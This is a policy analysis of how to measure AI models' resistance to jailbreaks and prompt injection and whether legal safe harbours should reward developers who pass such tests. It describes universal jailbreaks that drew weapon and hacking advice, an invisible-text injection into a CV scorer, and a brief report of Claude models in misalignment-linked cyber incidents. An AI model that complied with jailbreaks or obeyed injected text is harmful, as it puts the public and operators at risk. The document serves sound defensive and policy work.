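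The score also falls once the method is public. If a proficient user can adapt it to the developer's next model in an afternoon, finding the adapted method scores four points (one for time, two for expertise and one for equipment). Repeating it adds two points, so the total drops from 12 to 6.

### Expert hours to a universal jailbreak

A simpler measure for AI is the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 advanced systems since 2023 and found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the jailbroken models gave answers nearly as accurate as those of similar models without safeguards.

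AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the older one in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. Breaking the newer one took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new technique.

That ratio is imprecise. If each time comes from a single search and the chance of success stayed constant throughout, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1 to more than 1,000. The best evidence of a real improvement is that the public technique was enough against the older system but not against the newer one.

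The time experts need to break a model also depends heavily on the type of harm. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, reports that one model took about five hours to break for biology but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A certificate that gave one figure for the whole model would therefore be misleading. AISI attributes such differences mainly to how much work developers put into safeguards. In a public contest, general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attacks.

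More recent figures for attacker effort are still in hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that AISI's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied.

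OpenAI then used over 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, which would cost about $1 million at $1.50 per GPU-hour. According to the security company Penligent, AISI's experts still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. Spending on automated search is therefore a poor proxy for the time skilled people need to find a jailbreak. FAR.AI's dollar costs in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* have a similar limit, since they cover only the search its testers automated.

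### When the testers find nothing

OpenAI reported that four private red-teaming organisations had tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and found no jailbreak that met its criteria. A jailbreak had to unlock forbidden behaviour while leaving the model able to do the task well. Unlike ordinary users, the testers could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. OpenAI still thinks that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and aims to ensure that they take considerable time and effort to find.

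A search that ends without a break gives only a lower bound on the effort a break would take. If a team gives up after 300 hours, it would have needed more than 300, but that could mean 301 or 3,000. A report that a team found nothing is hard to interpret unless it includes the number of hours the team spent.

With an assumption about how searches go, a regulator can calculate a bound on the average. Suppose the chance of finding a jailbreak is the same in every hour, and the average time to a break is m hours. The probability of finding nothing in T hours is then

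e^(−T/m)

If attacks succeed at a constant rate, averaging one every m hours, the chance of seeing none in T hours falls below 5% when m is less than about T/3. After 300 hours without a successful attack, a regulator can therefore state with 95% confidence that the average is at least 100 hours.

Regulators also need to account for failed searches when they estimate attacker effort. Suppose three teams break a model after 20, 45 and 80 hours, and a fourth stops after 100 hours without success. The average is 48 hours if the fourth team is left out and 61 hours if it is counted as having succeeded at 100 hours. Both figures make the model look too weak. Under the same assumption of a constant chance of a break in each hour, the best estimate is the total time divided by the number of breaks, 245/3, or about 82 hours.

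The chance of success changes during testing. Teams try their best ideas early, which lowers the chance in later hours, but they also learn how the safeguards behave, which raises it. One team that spends 300 hours returning to the same ideas also tests the safeguards less thoroughly than three independent teams that spend 100 hours each.

### Bounties and contests

Developers also offer money for jailbreaks. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak that could help someone misuse an unreleased model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A successful claim shows that at least one capable person was willing to do the work at that price, but a lack of claims could mean that the work is worth more than $25,000 or that too few capable people tried.

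Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, explain why capable people may stay away. For jailbreaks related to such weapons, OpenAI and Anthropic accept only selected researchers, require a non-disclosure agreement and grade submissions by criteria researchers cannot see. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Other developers offer researchers less. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

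Anthropic has since opened an unpaid programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which anyone can join without a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to grade all reports by one standard and publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. To rate attacker effort, the clearinghouse would also have to collect the hours spent by people who searched and found nothing. Those people currently have no reason to report their hours.

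Public contests such as Gray Swan's avoid part of this problem because the organisers record failed attempts too. But one contestant may think for a day before making a single attempt while another makes 50 in an hour, so the number of attempts is only a rough measure of effort unless the organisers also record time.

All of these methods need an agreed definition of a successful attack. Soon after Fable 5's launch, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed a public claim that someone had jailbroken the model. If the developer decides what counts as a break, it can lengthen the measured time to a break by rejecting early ones.

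### Expert attacks on live systems

European banks have to undergo another kind of expert test, in which attackers go after the systems customers actually use. The European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks introduced a common method, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, made such tests compulsory for financial firms that authorities select, normally at least every three years. A test goes as follows:

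1. The firm and the authority choose critical functions to attack, such as payments. Only a small control team at the firm knows about the test.
2. Outside specialists study who would attack the firm and how, and write realistic scenarios.
3. A red team attacks the live systems for at least 12 weeks. If it gets stuck, the control team can give it information or access so that it can test what lies behind the obstacle.
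4. The attackers and defenders go through the attack together, and the firm plans its repairs. The authority then issues an attestation that the test followed the rules.

The bank must undergo a demanding test and fix any weaknesses it reveals. The test has no pass mark, and the attestation does not certify that the bank is secure. The requirement is a reasonable-expectation standard with a fixed schedule and procedure.

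An AI developer could undergo a similar test. The red team would open ordinary accounts, and the staff who watch for misuse would not be told about the test. The authority would record how long the team took to find a universal jailbreak, how long the developer took to notice the attack, and how long it then took to block it. If the team would have needed 40 hours to find a jailbreak but the developer closed all the team's accounts after 30, the safeguards worked even though the model alone would have failed.

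Such a test would cover safeguards that laboratory tests usually leave out. OpenAI, for example, can restrict or ban an account after repeated attempts to combine software exploits, even if no single request would justify a ban. The control team could also help. After 100 hours of attacking the outer filter, the red team could ask the developer to switch the filter off, and then measure how long the model itself resists attack.

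Testers who successfully attack a live AI service may obtain dangerous instructions, so the authority would have to vet the testers and control what they store. To test prompt injection, they should attack decoy accounts with invented emails and money, so that no customer suffers a loss.

Three years is also too long to wait when developers replace models within months. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend reviewing AI companies after major releases and serious incidents, with automated monitoring in between. They want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and they want the finding to lapse when an important assumption no longer holds. For example, a finding that an attack takes 40 hours might depend on the developer still running the same filter.

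### Designs that limit what injected text can do

Prompt injection allows a different approach, because developers can design an agent so that injected text can't choose its actions. Nasr and colleagues did not test their adaptive attacks on this kind of design. A well-known example is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

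Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the file name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. CaMeL handles the request in three steps:

1. A language model that sees only the user's request writes a short program: open the notes, find the address and file name, fetch the file and send it.
2. Another language model, which cannot use any tools, reads the notes and extracts the address and file name.
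3. Ordinary software runs the program. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks every action against security rules.

An instruction hidden in the notes cannot add a step such as "delete all files", because the program was complete before any model read the notes. The instruction can still make the second model extract the wrong address, but the software checks the address before sending the email. If the rules allow only people with access to the document to receive it, the software blocks an email to anyone else or asks the user.

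The design guarantees that untrusted text cannot change the planned actions or send data where the rules forbid. This holds however the text is worded and however many times an attacker tries, provided that the software has no relevant bugs and the rules are right. A developer therefore doesn't have to predict the next attack.

CaMeL makes agents somewhat less useful. In the AgentDojo benchmark, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% without it. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. CaMeL works least well when the right actions depend on text the agent has not yet read, as when a user writes "do whatever this email asks".

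CaMeL also leaves some attacks open. In the case of the recruiter whose model approved a CV because of a line of invisible text, CaMeL's second model could still read that line and return a top score, and the program would pass the score on. No rule would stop this, because the recruiter asked for a score. Someone also has to write the rules, and if the rules require approval too often, users may start approving everything without reading.

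Meta proposed a simpler requirement in 2025, the Agents Rule of Two. Without human supervision, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted content, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. An email assistant that reads strangers' messages, searches the inbox and sends replies has all three, so a person would have to approve some of its actions. A buyer can check this without knowing much about AI, but the rule is crude, because an agent with two of the properties can still do harm, such as posting false information from a malicious web page.

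A regulator could test whether a system meets a design requirement by assuming that every injection works. The tester would replace the output of the model that reads untrusted text with what an attacker would want, such as an order to pay a stranger €10,000. If the surrounding software still blocks the payment, that protection does not depend on the model's attack success rate. This test is more like checking a firewall's functions, which evaluators do well, than searching for unknown jailbreaks.

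**Why this does not work for jailbreaks**

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. A chatbot also causes harm through the answer itself, so limiting its tools does not help. The nearest equivalent to a safe design here would be a model that never learned the dangerous information. AISI has seen early evidence that removing certain harmful material from the training data can prevent harmful capabilities while preserving useful ones, but it is unclear how precisely this works in practice.

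In other areas, the dangerous knowledge is also useful. Anthropic points out that professional security testers do many of the same things as criminals, and that the difference is who does the work and with what authorisation. It therefore expects to block such requests in Fable 5 until it can limit them to users it knows are legitimate. Checking users' identity reduces the number of possible attackers, but the public version still needs safeguards that are hard to break.

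### Making effort ratings more reliable

**Testers differ in skill**

One team may need five hours to break a model that takes another team 50. A regulator can partly correct for this difference by having every team first attack the same set of older systems. If team A typically breaks those in half the time team B needs, 20 hours of team A's work on a new model are equivalent to roughly 40 hours of team B's. Several teams should attack each new model, and the certificate should give the range of their results.

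ENISA also tells laboratories to rate an attack as if outsiders had carried it out, so that special tools the laboratory has built over the years do not make a product look weaker. The same rule would help with AI red teams, but a score would still not apply to every attacker. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts, so a certificate should specify the attacker it describes.

**Developers control access**

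A developer can refuse testers access to a model before release. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI had been left out of an Anthropic model's pre-release testing for the first time. A law can remove this choice, as DORA did for banks. After release, testers can buy accounts, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that trying to get harmful answers breaks developers' terms of use, so researchers would need legal protection.

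For one round of tests, OpenAI gave AISI access to unreleased safeguards, versions of its models without some protections, and the written reasoning of its internal monitors. Such access helps testers find weaknesses faster, so the time they measure underestimates how long an ordinary attacker would need.

Smartcard evaluators address this problem by calculating two scores when a laboratory uses special test cards. One includes the points for obtaining the cards, and the other is for an attacker without them. The lower score normally counts. AI testers could likewise report how many hours they needed with special access and estimate how many they would have needed without it.

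**Skilled testers are scarce**

The shortage of expert testers matters more for agents than for general models. If 40 models a year each needed three person-months of expert testing, ten full-time experts could do the work. At the same rate, 4,000 agents a year would need 1,000 experts. Regulators could reserve expert testing for general models that have passed a cheap fixed test, and rely mainly on design requirements for agents.

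Evaluators can also reuse work. A new chip takes about three person-months to test, but a product built on a certified chip may take only one. An agent built on a certified model could likewise have a shorter evaluation focused on its tools and permissions. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting AI auditors, with specialist qualifications, to increase the supply of testers.

**AI makes attacks cheaper**

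This problem is the hardest to reduce, because the effort needed to break a model can fall even when the model stays the same. In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With such a tool, an attack that took an expert many hours may need only computing time. Testers should record labour, computing and account costs separately, so that a regulator can recalculate the total when one of them falls.

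A regulator can allow for falling costs by giving each certificate an expiry date. If an attack currently takes C hours, the standard requires at least F, and the effort halves every h months, the model will meet the standard for

h × log₂(C/F) months

Suppose a model takes 80 expert hours to break and the standard requires 20. The certificate should last at most a year if the effort halves every six months, or six months if it halves every three. Nobody has measured this halving time for jailbreaks, and a new tool can cut the effort suddenly. A regulator could therefore run the best available attack tools against certified models every month and withdraw a certificate early if a tool succeeds with less than the required effort.

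## Legal safe harbours that exist or have been proposed

Lawmakers can give a certificate legal force by limiting the damages victims can recover from a developer that holds one. Nine American states limit companies' liability after a data breach, most of them only if the company followed a recognised security framework. The European Union presumes that a product complies with the law if it follows an official standard. A safe harbour for jailbreaks or prompt injection could copy either approach.

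### Who has to prove what

Suppose a criminal jailbreaks a model and uses its answers to cause a $10 million loss. The victims can prove that the developer was careless. Without a safe harbour, a court would award them $10 million in compensation and $15 million in punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct. A regulator would also fine the developer $1 million. The table shows how different safe harbours would change this outcome.

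| Form of protection | Who has to prove what | What the victims receive |
|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | The developer shows that the immunity covers it. Its carelessness no longer matters. | Nothing |
| Affirmative defence | The victims prove their case as usual. The developer then has to prove that it met every condition of the defence. | Nothing if the developer proves it, otherwise $25 million |
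| Rebuttable presumption | The developer proves one fact, such as that it held a certificate. The victims then have to prove that it was careless anyway. | $25 million if they prove it, otherwise nothing |
| Protection from punitive damages | The victims prove their case. The developer proves that it met the conditions. | $10 million |
| Reduced penalties | The developer proves to the regulator that it met the conditions. | $25 million, but the fine is smaller |

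Immunity and an affirmative defence can leave victims with the same compensation, but immunity often ends a case sooner. A developer that raises an affirmative defence usually has to produce evidence that it met the defence's conditions, and the victims' lawyers can examine that evidence.

A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care may change little in a negligence case, because the plaintiff already has to prove carelessness. It matters more if the law also requires unusually strong evidence to rebut it, or if the company would otherwise have to prove its own compliance.

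Safe harbours for outside researchers instead protect people who try to jailbreak a model in good faith from legal action for doing so. They don't reduce what the developer owes to victims. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from NTIA, the agency that advises the US president on telecoms policy, reports that few commenters discussed safe harbours. A number of them wanted one for researchers and perhaps for some auditors, while some doubted that AI companies should have one for harm their systems cause. A legislature could adopt either kind without the other.

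### State laws on data breaches

Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026) compares the laws of nine states.

| State and year the law took effect | What the company has to do | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada, 2010 | Follow the payment card industry's security standard if it accepts cards, or encrypt data in transit if it does not | No damages, unless it caused the breach by gross negligence or on purpose |
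| Ohio, 2018 | Follow a written security programme based on a recognised framework | Affirmative defence to tort claims |
| Utah, 2021 | Much the same as Ohio | Affirmative defence to a wider range of claims |
| Connecticut, 2021 | Much the same as Ohio | No punitive damages, unless it was grossly negligent or worse |
| Iowa, 2023 | Much the same as Ohio, with a minimum level of spending | Affirmative defence to tort claims |
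| Tennessee, 2024, and Nebraska, 2025 | Avoid gross negligence and wilful misconduct | No liability in class actions |
| Texas, 2025 | Have fewer than 250 employees and a security programme suited to its size | No punitive damages |
| Oklahoma, 2026 | Use reasonable safeguards and notify people of breaches | No civil penalties, and an affirmative defence to claims under the same act |

Ohio's law became the model for several others. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a company must write, maintain and comply with a security programme. The programme must protect against anticipated threats and "reasonably conform" to a recognised framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework or the ISO 27000 standards. How much a company has to do depends on its size and resources, its activities, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security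 tools.

Ohio's act requires a company to manage its security in a recognised way, not to withstand any particular attack, so it does not set a fixed threshold of the kind FAR.AI or MLCommons uses. The Ohio State Bar Association points out that the act does not explain how a company can prove that its programme "reasonably conforms". Expert witnesses could argue about that much as they would about reasonable care, so the act gives companies less certainty than a test score would.

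Ohio's defence covers tort claims but not breaches of contract. Crowell & Moring warn that the state laws do not stop anyone from suing or remove every risk of action by regulators. Ohio's law applies to claims under Ohio law or in Ohio's courts, so a company with customers in other states can still face claims there. An AI developer whose model is available nationwide would have the same problem with any single state's safe harbour.

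**Conditions that would matter for AI**

Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025) describes a useful exception in Utah, where a company loses its defence if it had actual notice of a threat and did nothing about it. Under a similar rule for jailbreaks, a developer that ignored a researcher's report of a universal jailbreak could not rely on an earlier certificate. One drawback is that a company that makes reports hard to submit will have notice of fewer threats.

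To use Iowa's safe harbour defence, a company must spend at least as much on its security programme as its latest estimate of its maximum probable loss. The law firm Quinn Emanuel expects this to make the defence much less useful, because a company with a probable loss of $5 million would have to spend at least $5 million. Spending is also a poor measure of robustness, as OpenAI's costly search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 showed.

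States also differ in how long they give a company to comply with a revised framework. Ohio allows a year and Connecticut six months. If attackers replaced half of their methods every six months, three quarters would be new by the end of Ohio's year, so a grace period that suits company security policies could be too long for defences against jailbreaks.

The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Cybersecurity Program* (2025) sets requirements by number of employees. A company with fewer than 20 needs only simplified measures, including password policies and staff training. One with 20 to 99 needs moderate measures, including a published set of basic controls, and one with 100 to 249 has to follow a full framework. Headcount is a bad guide to risk for AI, because a company of 15 people can sell an agent to a million users.

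Even for data breaches, the Texas law may achieve little. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches* concludes that the law hardly changes the risk for businesses because it is narrow and ambiguous. For example, it applies to a business "in this state" but does not specify whether that means one incorporated in Texas or one that sells there.

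### Did the laws change security or litigation?

Ohio's legislature predicted that its law would discourage some lawsuits and help courts dispose of others faster. No study seems to have checked whether either happened, or whether companies in Ohio became more secure.

A safe harbour may have little effect on litigation because, according to the trade magazine Nebraska Banker, claimants' lawyers offer a settlement almost as soon as they file a case, before the company can raise its defence. If proving compliance costs $300,000 in legal fees and the claimants will settle for $200,000, a company with a perfect defence still saves $100,000 by settling. Immunity that a judge can apply at the start of a case would avoid this problem, but it would also end some cases before the victims could find out what the company had done.

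The evidence on security comes from other kinds of law. Grindal's 2021 dissertation, *What Work?*, used breach reports to examine three sets of data security rules and the FTC's case against Wyndham. Two sets of rules and the Wyndham case had no visible effect on the number of breaches. The third set, New York's rules for financial companies, was followed by about 27 fewer breaches in the next year. All four relied on penalties rather than protection, so they are not a direct test of safe harbours, but they also aimed to get companies to set up security programmes, which is what Ohio rewards.

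Kesari (2024) studied laws that require companies to tell people when their data has leaked. Many of these laws include a safe harbour that exempts encrypted data from notification. States that closed loopholes in the exemption had lower rates of reported identity theft. This suggests that an exemption can be too generous, though the states that tightened theirs may also have differed in other ways.

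A proper study of Ohio's law would have to compare Ohio with similar states. Quinn Emanuel cites figures showing that recorded data breaches nationwide rose from 1,278 in 2019 to 3,158 in 2024, so breaches in Ohio could have risen after 2018 even if the law had helped.

### Certainty for companies, losses for victims

Supporters of safe harbours think companies will invest more in security if they know that doing so will protect them in court. Curtiss (2026), in *Carrot Beats Stick*, argues for such incentives in cybersecurity, particularly in healthcare. For AI, a safe harbour that rewards testing would also make developers less afraid to look for jailbreaks that victims could later cite against them.

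Victims bear the main disadvantage of a safe harbour. The American consumer group Privacy Rights Clearinghouse objected in *New Ohio Law Leaves Residents Unprotected* that Ohio's law lets companies avoid compensating people whose data they lose. The group also predicted a race to the bottom, because a company that can satisfy the law by following a set list of steps has less reason to do what its own situation requires.

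That second objection depends on how strong the protection is. Suppose a developer already meets the conditions of a safe harbour and could prevent another $3 million a year of expected harm by spending $1 million on better monitoring. If it would have to compensate all the victims, the monitoring would save it $3 million in damages. Protection from punitive damages alone leaves that incentive intact, because the developer would still owe compensation, but full immunity removes it. The Connecticut and Texas laws therefore reward basic precautions without removing the incentive to go further, while Nevada's removes much of it.

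In 2024, Florida Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed a bill over the same disagreement. The bill would have protected local governments and companies from liability if they substantially complied with security standards. Radey Law's *Governor DeSantis Vetoes Cybersecurity Liability Protection Bill* (2024) reproduces his veto letter, in which he objected that the bill "incentivizes doing the minimum when protecting consumer data" and could leave victims without adequate recourse. The bill's sponsor, Mike Giallombardo, replied in Florida Trend's *Liability Protection* that full compliance "is nearly impossible", partly because the standards change so often.

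If a safe harbour requires perfect compliance, a company can lose its protection over an unimportant lapse, such as a late staff training session. But if substantial compliance is enough, a company may keep its protection even though the one measure it skipped would have stopped the attack. A law could avoid both results by making protection depend on whether the lapse contributed to the harm.

Florida's legislators tried again in 2025 with a bill that offered companies weaker protection. According to an analysis published by the Florida Legislature, private companies with a qualifying security programme would have been presumed not liable in class actions. Local governments would have had stronger protection, provided they also used multi-factor authentication and had disaster recovery plans.

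### The European presumption of conformity

In the EU, a company can use an official standard to show that its product meets a general legal requirement. For the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, the procedure is as follows:

1. The AI Act sets a general requirement. Article 15 demands an appropriate level of cybersecurity.
2. The European Commission asks the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to work out the details.
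3. A technical committee writes a draft. National standards bodies collect comments on it, and the committee revises the text.
4. If the Commission accepts the finished standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities presume that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers.

A provider may comply without following the standard, but it then has to show that its own solution is good enough. The Commission's Joint Research Centre says standards help small and medium-sized companies compete on more equal terms, since everyone works from the same document.

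The presumption of conformity is rebuttable, so an authority can still prove that a system breaks the law. It also covers only compliance with the AI Act, so someone harmed by a defective system can still sue for compensation under the new Product Liability Directive, even if the system followed every standard. If the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court presumes the product was defective. Failing to comply therefore hurts a company more in court than complying helps it, much as in American negligence cases.

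**The draft standard for AI cybersecurity**

The standard meant to cover attacks on AI systems, prEN 18282, is a draft. DIN, the German standards body, lists its publication date as 15 May 2026 and the end of the public enquiry as 15 July (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). A draft creates no presumption of conformity, and its text may still change.

The draft itself, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), combines required steps with judgement. A provider has to identify the circumstances in which its system operates, then the weaknesses, threats and risks that matter there. For each relevant type of attack, the provider chooses measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. For the recruiter's CV-scoring system, these might include removing invisible text before the model reads a CV and having a person review unusually high scores.

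The stated scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate, but the goal in the introduction is only "an appropriate level of cybersecurity", and the introduction says that nobody can eliminate every risk. A provider may replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with another, as long as it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. Neither the scope nor the introduction contains a maximum attack success rate.

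Any numerical thresholds would be in the draft's clause on acceptance criteria, which is less than a page long. That is too short to list many pass marks for each type of attack, so the clause probably explains how providers should set and justify their own. Other clauses cover what the tester assumes the attacker knows, when to repeat tests during a system's life, and red-team exercises. On this evidence, the draft is a reasonable-expectation standard with a compulsory procedure.

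The draft also contains little about the attacks that matter most for language models. It defines indirect and direct prompt injection, and its definition of direct injection is broad enough to include most jailbreaks. But its section on threats to generative AI is about a page long, while it has about two pages on data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data.

**Late standards and missing ones**

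Companies cannot yet rely on any harmonised standard for AI cybersecurity. According to Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the standards organisations missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for the high-risk standards and a later one in August 2025. By 21 October 2026, they had published one of the standards, on quality management for AI providers, and were still developing the rest.

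By October 2026, the European Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It directs their developers to a voluntary code of practice instead, but following the code does not create a presumption of conformity. The developers of the models that people most often try to jailbreak therefore cannot gain that presumption by meeting a European standard.

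The process raises a question of legitimacy as well as speed, because standards committees include experts from the companies that will have to comply, and the standards they write have legal effects. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency about how the standards organisations develop the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

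### Proposals for AI

Legislators in the United States have proposed several AI safe harbours with widely differing conditions. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would give developers immunity when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products to serve clients. Developers would have to publish documents describing the model and its instructions, and would lose the immunity if they acted recklessly. A developer could meet the publication requirement with a model that anyone can jailbreak. The bill limits the potential harm by covering only professional use, in which a trained person is supposed to check the model's answers.

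Under an early version of California's SB 813, also from 2025, the state's attorney general would have licensed private organisations to certify AI models. A certified developer would have had a defence in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. Each organisation would have written its own standards and submitted them to the attorney general. Fathom, which promoted the idea, argues that experts can update standards faster than legislators can.

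Competition between private certifiers could also lower standards, as it can when vendors choose their own laboratory. The defence would make this worse than in ordinary certification, because victims who had no say in choosing the certifier would bear the loss from a weak test. The attorney general could withdraw a certifier's licence, but might learn that its tests were weak only after someone had been harmed.

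The legal scholar James Dempsey proposed a plan for software in general in an article for *Lawfare* in 2024. The Biden administration's cybersecurity strategy had called for new liability rules for software, together with a safe harbour, and Dempsey worked out how the two could fit together. His plan has three parts:

1. A floor lists specific flaws that no product should contain, such as well-known coding errors. A maker is liable for harm caused by a flaw on the list.
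2. For flaws that are not on the list, courts ask whether the product was defective, as they do with other products.
3. A maker that followed good development practices is protected from liability for flaws that are hard to find, but not for those on the list.

The plan sets a fixed standard for what can reasonably be forbidden outright and leaves the rest to a judgement about conduct. For jailbreaks, the fixed standard could be a test like FAR.AI's, which assembles attacks from known components. If a criminal succeeded with one of those attacks, the developer would be liable however good its procedures were. If the criminal invented a new method, the developer could escape liability by proving that it had tested and monitored its model properly.

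This arrangement answers part of the objection that safe harbours reward the minimum, because meeting the floor is not enough to gain protection. The third part is difficult because developers of AI models have no established practices that reliably prevent jailbreaks, whereas software engineers broadly agree on how to avoid common coding errors. A court would have to decide whether a process was good without much evidence that any process works. Lawmakers would also need to update the list as new attacks become common knowledge, or the floor would gradually become too low.

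### The frontier AI laws and the White House accord

US state laws on the most advanced models do not follow any of these plans. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Each developer decides which levels of risk its framework treats as unacceptable. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law sets a pass mark for jailbreak resistance or protects compliant developers from lawsuits by people their models have harmed.

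Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The audit requirement could affect lawsuits even though it does not set a minimum test score. An auditor's report that a developer broke its own published framework would be useful evidence of negligence. A report that found no breach would help the developer's defence but would not decide the case.

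The White House accord of September 2026 relies on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Even if those standards include a jailbreak test, passing it will not give a company immunity from state tort law, because a voluntary agreement with the president cannot change what victims may claim. Immunity would require legislation from Congress or from each state.

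## What evidence would justify a safe harbour for model robustness

A legislature can justify a safe harbour for developers who pass a robustness test only if models that pass cause much less harm than models that fail. The difference has to be large enough to make up for giving protected developers less reason to do more than the test requires and leaving some victims without compensation.

Suppose 20 developers each sell one model. Ten models pass a test and ten fail, and each failing model causes $10 million of harm a year. The legislature then gives immunity to every developer whose model passes, and five more developers improve their models enough to pass. But all 15 protected developers drop precautions the test does not measure, which adds $1 million of harm per model.

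| | If a passing model first caused $4 million of harm | If a passing model first caused $9 million of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Total yearly harm before the law | $140 million | $190 million |
| Total yearly harm after the law | $125 million | $200 million |
| Part of the new total that victims cannot recover | $75 million | $150 million |

The law reduces harm by $15 million in the first case and increases it by $10 million in the second. Even in the first case, victims may reasonably object that the improvement comes at their expense.

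The example also assumes that working to pass the test makes a model safer. If the test only separates careful developers from careless ones, as may be true of Cyber Essentials, persuading five more developers to get a certificate might change very little.

Nobody can measure these totals before the law exists, but researchers can test four claims on which its benefit depends:

1. A system's score predicts how often attackers will break it in real use.
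2. A developer cannot cheaply raise the score without making the system more resistant.
3. The score applies to the system that customers use.
4. The score stays valid for as long as the protection lasts.

### Does the score predict later breaks?

The most direct study would score every system at release, follow it for a year and count the serious breaks. Suppose that within a year attackers seriously break 30% of the systems that failed the test and 10% of those that passed. A study with about 60 systems in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Gray Swan's public tracker already covers nearly half that many models, so researchers could collect enough systems within a few years.

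Serious harm is much rarer than a break. If 3% of systems that fail the test and 1% of those that pass led to a serious incident within a year, the study would need about 770 systems in each group to detect the difference. Researchers will therefore have to count breaks and estimate separately how much harm a break causes.

A simple count of breaks would be misleading, because well-known models, like popular firewalls, attract more attackers than obscure ones. To correct for this, researchers could pay the same teams to attack each system for, say, 40 hours every quarter, and report those results separately from breaks that outsiders find.

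They would also need a definition of a serious break. Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others can obtain it. The sum of these four scores gives a level from 0 to 4. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a similar rating.

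Anthropic's scale for rating jailbreaks helps developers decide how urgently to respond, so a study of robustness would have to adapt it. A jailbreak scores zero for ease of access if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but the model is as vulnerable to it as it would be if the jailbreak were public. The study should record the ease-of-access score separately from the others.

The graders should be independent and not know which systems passed. Amazon researchers found the jailbreak that led the US government to restrict Fable 5. Anthropic then reported that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 on Anthropic's scale, whatever its other scores. A study might therefore record no serious break for Fable 5 that month if Anthropic did the grading, but one if the government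 did.

The test's requests also have to represent real misuse. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise an older comparison that found its highest success rates, over 80%, for requests about political activities. They argue that these requests were not really harmful. A score based on such requests would not help predict harm.

To find out whether certification itself makes systems safer, a regulator could offer free testing and help with repairs to a random half of the developers who apply. If their systems later had fewer breaks than those of the other half, the difference could not be explained by careful developers being more likely to seek certification.

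The evidence is limited and mixed. Timm and colleagues compared random and expert-built jailbreaks across ten combinations of model and type of harm, and found a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates. Random search therefore identified largely the same weak points as expert design, but the comparison covered only two models, and both methods used the same components. Evidence from alignment auditing, a neighbouring field, is less encouraging. After Claude models were involved in real cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not led it to expect misalignment that severe.

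### Can a developer raise the score cheaply?

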